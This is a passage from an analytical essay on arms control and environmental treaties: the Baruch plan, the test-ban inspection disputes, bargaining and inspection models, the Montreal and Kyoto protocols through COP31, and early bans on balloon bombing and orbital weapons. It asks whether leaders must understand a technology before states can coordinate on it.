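The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium deposits. The plan asked it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early survey of Soviet resources as one of Baruch's changes, but Barnard and colleagues had also made raw materials the authority's first job, and had assured American readers that the United States would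 still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway. Their gentler plan would therefore have put the Soviet Union at a similar disadvantage.

The Soviet position did shift. In July Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Soviet diplomats appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, the historian David Holloway writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, but placed it within the Security Council system, where he had a veto.

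On 30 December the commission adopted its report, including Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

### What Truman and Stalin understood

Truman knew what the bomb could do. In July 1945 he called it "the most terrible bomb in the history of the world" in his diary. A year later he told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm. The United States was also demobilising quickly, and American officials relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe, as OSTI notes.

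His government greatly overestimated how long its monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, described the comparison between Soviet and American industry as "oxcart-versus-automobile", and one war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Because a longer monopoly is worth more, this mistake made international control look like a bigger sacrifice than it was.

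But correcting the mistake might not have led to a deal. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe think credible intelligence about Soviet progress could have strengthened their case. A leader who learns that his lead is short has reason to bargain it away before it disappears, but also reason to attack while he still has it.

Stalin's understanding is harder to judge. In September 1946 he told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He was probably hiding his concern, since in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build one. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe he did not much fear the bomb or an arms race, and expected either to catch up or to compensate with larger conventional forces. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would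 never have given up building a bomb, and that he "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If Gromyko's recollection was accurate, Stalin refused to give up building a bomb partly because he understood that Truman would keep his.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better-informed policymaking would probably not have been enough to achieve atomic control. They think control would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, less conflict over Europe and Asia, equal military strength, or leaders with much more foresight about an arms race. Such foresight would be a deeper understanding of the danger, so their conclusion gives more reason to doubt the value of better briefings than the value of understanding in general.

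Leaders could understand both the physics and the plan and still disagree about which country should be exposed during the transition. If the Soviet Union opened its territory to inspection first, the Americans could locate its plants while the United States still had bombs. If the United States disarmed first, it would have to trust a closed country not to build bombs in secret. More gradual stages could have reduced both risks, but each government would still have needed a reason to believe that the other would complete the later stages.

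### The experts who agreed in Geneva

A ban on nuclear tests required much less of states than Baruch's plan, because they could keep the weapons they already had. It also had strong public support after an American test in the Pacific in March 1954 showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout. The main difficulty was checking compliance. An explosion in the air spreads debris that other countries can collect, but an underground explosion may look like a small earthquake from a distance.

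In the summer of 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts. They agreed that about 170 land stations and ten ships could monitor a test ban for explosions as small as about 5 kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would visit the sites of tremors that the instruments could not identify. Negotiations on a treaty began that October, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union soon stopped testing for almost three years.

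The scientists had based their estimates for underground explosions largely on a single American test. After more tests in October 1958, American scientists concluded that the signals were weaker than they had thought, and that the network would be reliable only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge cavity could muffle its signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a 300-kiloton explosion could look like a 1-kiloton one. Soviet scientists suspected that the Americans were looking for excuses. Whatever the motive, better knowledge of seismology made a complete ban harder to negotiate because it gave the Americans reasons to ask for more inspections.

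Khrushchev called inspection a cover for spying, and he did have secrets to protect. Foreigners travelling around the Soviet Union to examine tremors might have discovered how few long-range missiles he had.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States first asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil and gradually reduced its demand to seven in early 1963. The Soviet Union offered three in 1960, withdrew the offer in 1961, and offered two or three in December 1962.

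A simple calculation shows why the remaining gap between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose the instruments leave 60 unidentified tremors a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. With three visits they have a 23% chance of catching at least one test, and with seven they have a 47% chance. If there is only one secret test, the chances are 5% and 12%. The inputs are invented, and real inspectors would not choose at random, but the results show that even the seven inspections the Americans wanted might have missed a careful cheat. A government that accepted either number would have to rely mainly on its own instruments and on its rival's fear of being exposed.

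The two sides also misunderstood each other's terms. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had suggested that two to four inspections would be enough, but Dean denied it. In April 1963 Khrushchev complained to the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three, and the Americans had then asked for more. A clearer message might have prevented this quarrel, but the US Senate, which had to approve any treaty, would still not have accepted three inspections.

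In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow gave up on banning underground tests. The treaty their governments signed on 5 August prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, all of which they could monitor from outside each other's territory. It provides for no inspectors. Both superpowers carried out more tests after signing it than before, and nearly all the later tests were underground. The treaty sharply reduced fallout but did much less to slow the arms race.

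The difficulty of detecting underground tests explains why the treaty left them out, but not why leaders signed in 1963. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed one in 1961. Khrushchev refused both times, although neither proposal required inspectors on Soviet soil. By the summer of 1963, he and Kennedy had been through the Cuban missile crisis, both countries had completed large series of atmospheric tests, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China. Fear probably helped, but it is impossible to separate its effect from those of the completed tests and the quarrel with China.

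### Bargaining over terms and enforcing them

Leaders may agree that they need a treaty and still disagree about its terms. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) argues that states must first bargain over terms and then enforce the agreement. Enforcement is easier when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but bargaining is harder, because a state that wins better terms will enjoy them for longer.

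Suppose two treaties would each be useful for the next 30 years. One gives State A a benefit of 3 a year and State B a benefit of 1, and the other does the reverse. Without a treaty, both get nothing. If A accepts its worse treaty now, it gets 30. If it holds out for *t* years and B then gives way, A gets 3 × (30 − *t*), which is more than 30 if *t* is below 20. If the treaties would be useful for only three years, A would gain by holding out only if B gave way in less than two. B can make the same calculation, so both may hold out and get nothing for years.

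A leader who realises that a technology will shape world politics for decades therefore has more reason to want an agreement, but also more reason to hold out for good terms. In 1946 the great powers were bargaining over who would have the advantage at each stage of control. In the test ban talks, the dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven was also partly about bargaining, although the number affected enforcement.

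Fearon's argument applies to states that want a deal, and it is doubtful that either side wanted one in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe think the Truman administration had given up hope of one by the middle of that year and that both governments were negotiating for propaganda. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the general point that rivals have to be open to a deal before it is worth working out how to enforce one.

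### When inspection reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use a model to show why inspection often fails even when both sides want a deal and fear only that the other will cheat. One state may arm secretly, and the other may respond by attacking or by arming too. Both could avoid the resulting losses if the first state promised not to arm and the second offered it better terms in return.

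Inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two states cannot reach a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

In the model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was arming, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The second state would notice any cheating at once, so it could respond as quickly as it would without a deal. Coe and Vaynman therefore see the exposure of other secrets, not the temptation to cheat, as the main obstacle.

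They also explain why states sometimes accept agreements without inspectors. If a state can see enough from outside, through means such as spies or satellites, it can accept what they call a "closed" deal. The 1963 treaty fits this description well. The theory explains the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 less well, because states signed it without any reliable way of checking compliance.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods:

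- After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use inspections to help overthrow him.
- Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general limit on arms would have required, because they might have revealed its military weaknesses. France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The great powers did limit large warships, which they could count without inspectors.
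- During the Cold War, most superpower agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The INF Treaty of 1987 was an exception, and Coe and Vaynman argue that it became possible because inspections had come to seem less dangerous.

The Iraqi case is the most striking because it shows that a state may refuse inspection even when it has no weapons to hide. But fear of spying was not Saddam's only motive, since he also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have weapons. The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which makes them important cases, but we can't tell from this figure how much of that spending resulted from inspection problems. Leaders with other reasons to reject a treaty may also find it convenient to blame spies.

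The Acheson-Lilienthal plan can be seen as an attempt to make inspection less intrusive, since inspectors would no longer have to judge the purpose of every national plant. It succeeded only in part, because someone would still have had to search the Soviet Union for secret mines and factories. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have reassured the Americans without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's existence.

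### Whether enough fear would open the gates

Leaders who fear a technology enough might decide that exposing their secrets is the smaller danger. But inspections thorough enough to deter cheating can also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. Suppose, hypothetically, that a state gains 3 if it cheats without being caught and loses 1 if it is caught. Inspectors then need at least a 75% chance of catching it for the expected loss to match the expected gain. Suppose also that the other state can break the deal and use the inspectors' information to attack, which gains it 8*p* and loses it 5, where *p* is the chance of detection. It will keep the deal only if *p* is 62.5% or less, so no level of inspection satisfies both states and no deal is possible.

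Now suppose both leaders come to fear an arms race more, so that each loses an extra 1 if the deal collapses. A cheat who is caught now loses 2, so inspectors need only a 60% chance of catching him. A state that breaks the deal to attack now loses 6, so the other state will tolerate inspections with up to a 75% chance of detection. Fear has lowered the minimum and raised the maximum, so any chance of detection between 60% and 75% will support a deal.

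But leaders may also learn that the technology could win a war outright. If this raises the gain from successful cheating from 3 to 8, inspectors need an 80% chance of catching a cheat, and a deal is impossible again. Understanding the technology makes a deal possible only if fear of a race grows faster than fear that a rival will win it by cheating.

Baruch told the commission that terror had never stopped people from using a weapon, and it did not produce his inspection system either. The test ban gives more support to the view that fear can lead states to agree. After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev renewed his offer of inspections and Kennedy reduced the number he demanded. They still could not agree on how many to allow, and they chose a treaty that needed no inspectors.

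Inspectors entered Soviet missile bases under the INF Treaty, long after leaders had learned what nuclear weapons could do. By then Gorbachev was more willing to open his country to foreigners and saw less danger in it. American officials had spent years demanding the right to inspect any suspicious site at short notice. When Soviet negotiators accepted the principle in 1987, the Americans retreated from the demand, partly because their intelligence agencies and weapons manufacturers did not want Soviet inspectors inspecting their sites.

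## Ozone and climate agreements compared

Environmental treaties largely avoid the obstacle that blocked many arms agreements, because governments can limit pollution without letting rivals inspect their missile bases. Ozone depletion and climate change are especially useful to compare because in both cases scientists identified a danger that nobody could see, and international panels explained it to governments. One treaty almost eliminated the chemicals that destroy ozone, but three decades of climate agreements have not stopped greenhouse gas emissions from rising.

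### A hypothesis about spray cans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, partly because they don't burn or poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and frees chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions that destroy ozone release the atom again. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, and researchers had already linked ozone loss to skin cancer.

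Americans reacted before anyone had measured any damage to the ozone layer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports that consumers quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays, at little cost. European governments called the same research speculative. Britain, which earned foreign exchange by exporting CFCs, was among the most reluctant to restrict them.

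Further research at first weakened the case for controls. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered the estimate to between 2% and 4%. American delegates told an international meeting in 1982 that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

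Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since measurements began in 1957. None of the computer models had predicted this "ozone hole".

### What governments knew when they signed

In Montreal on 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed a protocol that required industrialised countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by 1999. Developing countries had ten more years to comply.

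The signatories had a detailed 1986 assessment, led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization, which concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses. But they did not know what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected a change in air circulation or nitrogen compounds produced by solar activity. In August and September 1987, an American expedition flew instruments into the hole from southern Chile and found that ozone was lowest where a chlorine compound was most abundant. It announced its findings on 30 September, two weeks after the signing.

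The Ozone Trends Panel, another group of scientists convened by NASA, confirmed in March 1988 that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Sunstein lists this panel among the assessments that helped bring about the Montreal Protocol, but it reported six months after the treaty was signed, so it can only help explain why governments later tightened it.

Scholars also disagree about how much the ozone hole mattered. Sunstein thinks it transformed the negotiations, in large part because it was vivid. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates never discussed it and relied on models of the global ozone layer. Both accounts may be right, because the hole could have alarmed voters and companies without affecting the delegates' calculations.

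The political scientists Sprinz and Vaahtoranta point out in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994) that the disproportionate thinning near the poles became clear only after the Montreal Protocol. Governments therefore signed without knowing exactly which countries would suffer most, though they knew which ones made CFCs.

The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can accept costly limits before scientists have settled the cause of the most alarming evidence, in this case the Antarctic ozone hole. It does not refute the claim that leaders must understand a technology before they can coordinate on it, because governments that accepted the 1986 assessment had the main effects and stakes roughly right by the standards of the day.

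### Why the United States wanted a treaty

Sunstein's explanation is that Americans had far more to gain than to lose. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask Ronald Reagan for strong action. Within his administration, the EPA wanted deep cuts but the White House budget office was sceptical. Benedick called a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers a "major break", because it found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. The Council and the EPA both expected ozone loss to cause more than five million extra deaths from skin cancer by 2165.

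The EPA estimated the cost to the United States at about $21 billion and the benefit at about $3.6 trillion. Most of the benefit lay far in the future, so the estimate depended heavily on how much weight the analysts gave to people not yet born. But the estimated benefit was about 170 times the cost, so it could have been much too high and the true benefit would still have exceeded the cost.

The payoffs explain why this differs from an arms race. Let *c* be what it costs a country to obey a treaty's limits, *a* the benefit it gets from its own cuts, and *A* the benefit it gets if every country makes the cuts. If the benefits of different countries' cuts simply add up, there are three possibilities:

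- If *c* is less than *a*, the country should make the cuts whatever others do.
- If *c* is between *a* and *A*, it gains from a treaty that everyone obeys but gains more by cheating. If other countries are in the same position, they face a prisoner's dilemma.
- If *c* is more than *A*, the country loses even if everyone obeys.

By the EPA's figures, the United States would have gained more than $1 trillion by making the cuts even if no other country did, so ozone fell into the first category. American officials needed scientists to tell them about *a* and *A*, but they did not need to trust the Soviet Union or anyone else. The study may have mattered less than Benedick thought, since even a rough comparison would have favoured controls. Reagan also had a skin cancer removed from his nose in 1985, but nobody knows whether that affected his decision.

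DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, dismissed the ozone hypothesis in the 1970s but endorsed international limits in 1986. Sunstein considers its reasons unclear. CFCs were not very profitable, the company worried about its reputation, and it probably expected to be ahead of foreign competitors in selling replacements.

Cheap substitutes for CFCs were partly a result of the treaty. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could produce them within about five years if regulation created a market, so governments were acting on a forecast when they signed the treaty in 1987. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. The Ozone Trends Panel announced its findings on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. The sequence is good evidence that new information changed a decision, though the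 decision was made by a company that expected to profit from the substitutes.

Margaret Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, is a weaker example than her later reputation suggests. Her government resisted strict controls on CFCs before the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. She also overruled her environment department, which had been willing to sign a 1985 treaty on acid rain. She became a prominent advocate of saving the ozone layer only in 1988 and 1989, after scientists had confirmed the cause of the hole. Her support may have helped governments strengthen the protocol in London in June 1990, when they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, but it came too late to explain why they signed it.

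### How the treaty gained members

Self-interest explains the American position better than it explains why poorer countries joined. A country outside the treaty could have kept using CFCs and attracted factories from countries inside it, which would have undone some of the benefit. DuPont wanted wide participation because it feared that production would move to countries that had not signed.

The negotiators responded with trade restrictions. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Later, they also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and importing certain products containing CFCs from them.

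Suppose a country saves 6 units by staying out of the protocol but loses trade worth 10 if every other country joins, and proportionately less if only some do. It should join only if members account for more than 60% of the world market, so the trade restrictions have turned its choice into a kind of trust game. The protocol could take effect only after countries with at least two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. At that point the country would lose trade worth about 6.7 by staying out, more than the 6 it would save, so it should join.

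Governments that joined to protect their trade did not have to understand the chemistry of the stratosphere or worry about it. Money also mattered, since India and China joined only after the London meeting had created a fund to cover developing countries' costs. The effects of the fund and the trade restrictions are hard to separate, because members seldom had to impose the restrictions, which leaves little evidence of how much the threat influenced governments. Sunstein acknowledges that Barrett, the economist whose theory of climate thresholds inspired the student experiments, gives enforcement a larger role in Montreal's success than Sunstein himself does.

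By 2007, emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%.

### Firmer facts and weaker limits on climate

In 1988 governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess research on global warming. Their delegates approve its main summaries line by line, so the summaries show what governments would accept in public, but not what any president or prime minister understood.

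| What the IPCC concluded about human influence on warming | What governments agreed next |
|---|---|
| 1990: the warming so far could be largely natural | 1992 convention: industrialised countries aim to return emissions to 1990 levels, with no binding limit |
| 1995: the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence | 1997 Kyoto Protocol: binding limits for industrialised countries |
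| 2007: humans very likely caused most of the recent warming | 2009 Copenhagen Accord: voluntary pledges |
| 2013: the probability is at least 95% | 2015 Paris Agreement: countries must submit pledges but need not meet them |

Limits on emissions became stricter between 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, while the scientific evidence was still fairly weak. After Kyoto, the evidence grew much stronger, but the limits became voluntary. The later agreements did cover more countries. Kyoto placed no limits on China or India, whose emissions were growing fast, while almost every country made a pledge under Paris.

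In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any treaty that bound industrialised countries without also binding developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution contained no objection to the science. Bill Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

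Sunstein argues that Americans saw Kyoto as a bad deal, whatever its real merits. He draws on the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who estimated in 2000 that the treaty would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. If they were right, *c* was greater than *A*, and the treaty would not have been worthwhile for the United States even if everyone had been guaranteed to comply. These estimates came after the Senate's vote, so they cannot have caused it, and other economists thought the damage from warming would be far greater. The lawyer Daniel Magraw, responding to Sunstein, criticised his reliance on cost-benefit analysis and said he played down the differences between the two problems. One obvious difference is that a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, while nearly every business and household burns fossil fuels.

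The United States pushed for limits on CFCs but resisted limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain did the opposite. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) also emphasises this reversal. Both countries had excellent scientists throughout, so a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain it. Costs explain it better. Britain had a large CFC industry to protect in the 1980s, but in the 1990s its power companies were replacing coal with natural gas for commercial reasons, which made its Kyoto target easy to meet.

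Barrett blames Kyoto's failure mainly on its lack of an enforcement mechanism. Canada, for example, was far above its limit when it announced in 2011 that it was leaving the protocol, and it faced no penalty. The Copenhagen Accord and the agreements made in Cancún a year later identified 2°C of warming as dangerous, but they were not binding and had no penalties for failure. Agreeing on 2°C also did not establish where the threshold actually lies, and the student groups cooperated reliably only when they knew the threshold.

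Barack Obama's conduct in Paris is better evidence than the Senate's vote that a leader can accept the science and still avoid binding limits. He considered climate change a grave threat, but his negotiators insisted on voluntary targets because a treaty with binding ones would have needed approval from two thirds of the Senate. In the final hours, they had "shall" changed to "should" in a sentence on rich countries' targets.

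### Pledges and politics up to the end of 2026

Countries' pledges fall short of the goal they adopted in Paris, which was to keep warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C this century if countries carry out all their pledges, and up to 2.8°C if they only continue their current policies, according to the Dutch environmental agency PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming* (2025) reports that only 60 parties, with 63% of global emissions, had submitted new pledges for 2035.

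UNEP's projection of warming based on pledges was about 0.3°C lower than the year before, but 0.1°C of that came from a change in method. The science magazine Eos reported that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would probably cancel another 0.1°C, leaving an improvement of only about 0.1°C. Projected warming has fallen more since governments adopted the Paris Agreement, when UNEP was projecting 3–3.5°C. Voluntary pledges may have contributed to this decline, but so did the falling price of solar and wind power.

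Donald Trump's second withdrawal of the United States from the Paris Agreement, which Joe Biden had rejoined in 2021, took effect in January 2026. That month Trump also announced that the country would leave the 1992 convention and the IPCC. He had told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that climate change was the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". If he meant it, he rejected the science, so his withdrawal is not an example of a leader understanding a danger and still refusing to cooperate. He may also have chosen the argument because it suited a policy of expanding oil and gas production.

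The governments that remained also disagreed with one another. Their annual conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026 without its planned "Antalya Pact". According to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), the final draft acknowledged that warming would exceed 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected to it. Das (2026) reports in *COP31 ends with no major deal* that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said there was no consensus in the room but no ambiguity in the science.

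Some of the governments most worried about warming helped stop the Antalya pact at COP31 because they thought it too weak. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text called for a transition away from fossil fuels. They write that many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its gaps on finance. The conference did adopt 46 narrower decisions, on subjects such as carbon markets and adaptation to a warmer climate, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. But governments did not agree on their programme for cutting emissions faster or on what national pledges should contain.

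Developing countries also complained in Antalya about the EU's charge on the carbon content of certain imports. Like Montreal's trade restrictions, the charge gives other countries a reason to limit their pollution, but the EU imposed it alone. Trade measures are also harder to apply to carbon dioxide than to CFCs, because making almost any product causes some emissions.

### Vulnerability and cost

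Sprinz and Vaahtoranta offer a general explanation of why countries with access to the same science take different positions. They classify each country by how much damage a pollution problem does to it (its ecological vulnerability) and how much it would have to spend to reduce the pollution (its abatement cost).

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander: has little reason to act, but could do so cheaply | Pusher: demands strict rules |
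| **High abatement cost** | Dragger: resists strict rules | Intermediate: wants protection, but finds it expensive |

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, report that the predictions were largely correct for ozone, though not in every case. The scheme classed the United States as an intermediate and West Germany as a dragger, but both supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations. For acid rain, the scheme explained the pushers well, but most countries in the other three groups did little.

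Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's model did worse on climate than on ozone. Ian Rowlands tested it on 24 countries and found that 11 behaved as it predicted. Random guessing among his three kinds of behaviour (active, passive and obstructive) would have been right about eight times. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that the model may need to include domestic politics. They also discuss interviews by Yasuko Kawashima, who found that leaders in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had pushed for cuts in carbon dioxide regardless of the evidence about damage or cost.

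Sprinz and Vaahtoranta say that a country's vulnerability may not be enough to make its government act, but that the "scientifically informed perception" of a risk can. Understanding therefore has a role in the scheme, although vulnerability itself does not depend on what leaders know. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their own forests were damaged, although the pollution had been there before.

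Leaders can also be wrong about costs. A government that overestimates the price of replacing CFCs will delay even if it fully understands ozone depletion. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that countries accepted stricter ozone rules as substitutes became cheaper, and that countries with clean technology to sell favoured stricter rules. Telling leaders about a cheap remedy may therefore help an agreement as much as telling them more about the danger.

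A government's interests can also influence which facts it accepts. British and American officials had access to the same papers on CFCs, but those whose industry had more to lose found the evidence less convincing. A government's doubts about the science may result from its opposition to a treaty rather than cause it.

### Which kinds of knowledge matter

In *Knowledge, Power, and Interests in Environmental Regime Formation* (2003), the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov asked which facts governments need before they can form an agreement. He distinguished between knowledge of a problem's extent, causes and consequences, and compared ozone depletion with deforestation.

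Before the Montreal Protocol, scientists were unsure how much ozone the world had lost and what had caused the Antarctic hole. But they were fairly confident that any serious loss would let through more ultraviolet radiation and cause more skin cancer, and that no country could protect itself by controlling only its own emissions. By contrast, experts on forests had good information on how fast forests were disappearing and why, but much less on how clearing them in one country harmed others. Governments discussed a forest treaty before the 1992 Rio conference but settled for a non-binding statement of principles.

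Dimitrov concludes that reliable knowledge of a problem's cross-border consequences matters most, because governments need it to work out what an agreement is worth to them, and that knowledge of the problem's extent matters much less. In the terms used earlier for anti-satellite weapons, leaders who only partly understand the technology's effects can still coordinate if they understand the stakes well.

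Two cases cannot prove a rule, and these two differ in other ways. Forests lie inside national borders, and countries such as Malaysia and Brazil opposed a treaty as an attack on their sovereignty. They might have done so even if they had known exactly how deforestation would affect other countries. Climate change is a harder case for Dimitrov's argument, because governments have known for decades that emissions in one country cause damage in others and still have no binding limits. His theory can explain part of this, since the planet's average temperature is much easier to predict than the damage to a particular country. But the danger that rising seas pose to the Marshall Islands has been clear for a long time, and this has not persuaded large emitters to accept binding limits for the islands' sake.

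### Whether there would have been talks without the science

A strong objection to explanations based on interests is that scientists had to discover ozone depletion and climate change before diplomats could negotiate about them. People can't see or smell ozone depletion, and a patient with skin cancer had no reason to suspect CFCs from other people's refrigerators. Without Molina and Rowland's hypothesis, the United States would have been just as vulnerable but would not have known that it had an interest in banning CFCs. Carbon dioxide's danger was also hard to notice, because the gas is harmless to breathe at ordinary concentrations.

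Sprinz and Vaahtoranta do not deny this, but they object that scientific understanding, public pressure and international institutions cannot by themselves explain why governments responded so differently. If Britain and the United States both knew about a danger, that knowledge cannot explain why they disagreed, though it could still be one reason they negotiated.

The reply therefore shows that someone had to discover these dangers and tell governments about them, but not that each leader who signed had to understand them, since some countries may have joined the Montreal Protocol for trade or financial reasons. It also applies less well to dangers that are obvious without a scientific panel, as the atomic bomb's power to destroy a city was in August 1945.

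## Agreements reached with little understanding of the technology

A single agreement between leaders who demonstrably did not understand a technology would refute the claim that leaders must always understand a technology before states can coordinate on it. Early bans on new weapons are good candidates, because states adopted some of them before anyone knew what the weapons could do.

### Bombs from balloons

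In 1899 delegates from 26 states met in The Hague for a peace conference called by Tsar Nicholas II. The Russian programme included a ban on dropping explosives from balloons, which armies had used only on a small scale, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. The delegates were ready to make the ban permanent until an American army captain, William Crozier, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that existing balloons could not be steered and would drop their bombs on soldiers and civilians alike, but that better aircraft might one day hit their targets and shorten wars.

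The text they adopted, *Declaration (IV,1)*, also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", which meant machines nobody had built. It applied only to wars between its parties, who gave up very little, and none of them is known to have broken the ban before it expired in September 1905.

By the second Hague conference in 1907, the Wright brothers had flown, and France and Germany had working airships. Lagen.nu reports that progress in flight made many states, especially the great powers, more reserved about a ban. Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified a new declaration, while France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia stayed out. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya. In 1899 no government had known who would lead in the air, and governments became less willing to accept a ban as they learned more.

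Crozier was not a head of government, so his argument does not show what the Tsar or President McKinley thought. But nobody in 1899, leaders included, could have known what bombing from aeroplanes would do to a city or how rivals would respond to it. A leader who accepted the best evidence of his day understood balloons well enough, but there was no evidence about the "new methods" he was also banning.

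### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit also covered a weapon that no state had deployed, but American leaders had studied this one closely. In July 1962 the United States set off a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. It damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025).

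American intelligence agencies also compared orbital bombs with ordinary missiles. They concluded in the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63* (1963) that the Soviet Union could put a nuclear weapon in orbit at any time but would gain little military power by doing so. Its existing missiles could carry similar warheads more accurately and reliably. A force of five to ten armed satellites would cost about $1 billion to set up and another $0.5–1 billion a year to maintain. The Soviet Union was then spending $6–6.5 billion a year on all its long-range forces. The agencies thought Soviet leaders might still launch an armed satellite to impress the world, but put the chance at less than even.

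President Kennedy's advisers at first unanimously opposed a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. According to Porteous, they feared that foreign inspectors would expose American spy satellites, and they knew that the United States could not detect a warhead in orbit. Kennedy rejected their advice and asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat privately told Raymond Garthoff, an American official, that the Soviet government had also been "very wary" of inspectors. Garthoff said the Americans would not demand them, and Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, soon proposed a ban. The UN General Assembly adopted one in October, and states wrote it into the Outer Space Treaty in 1967.

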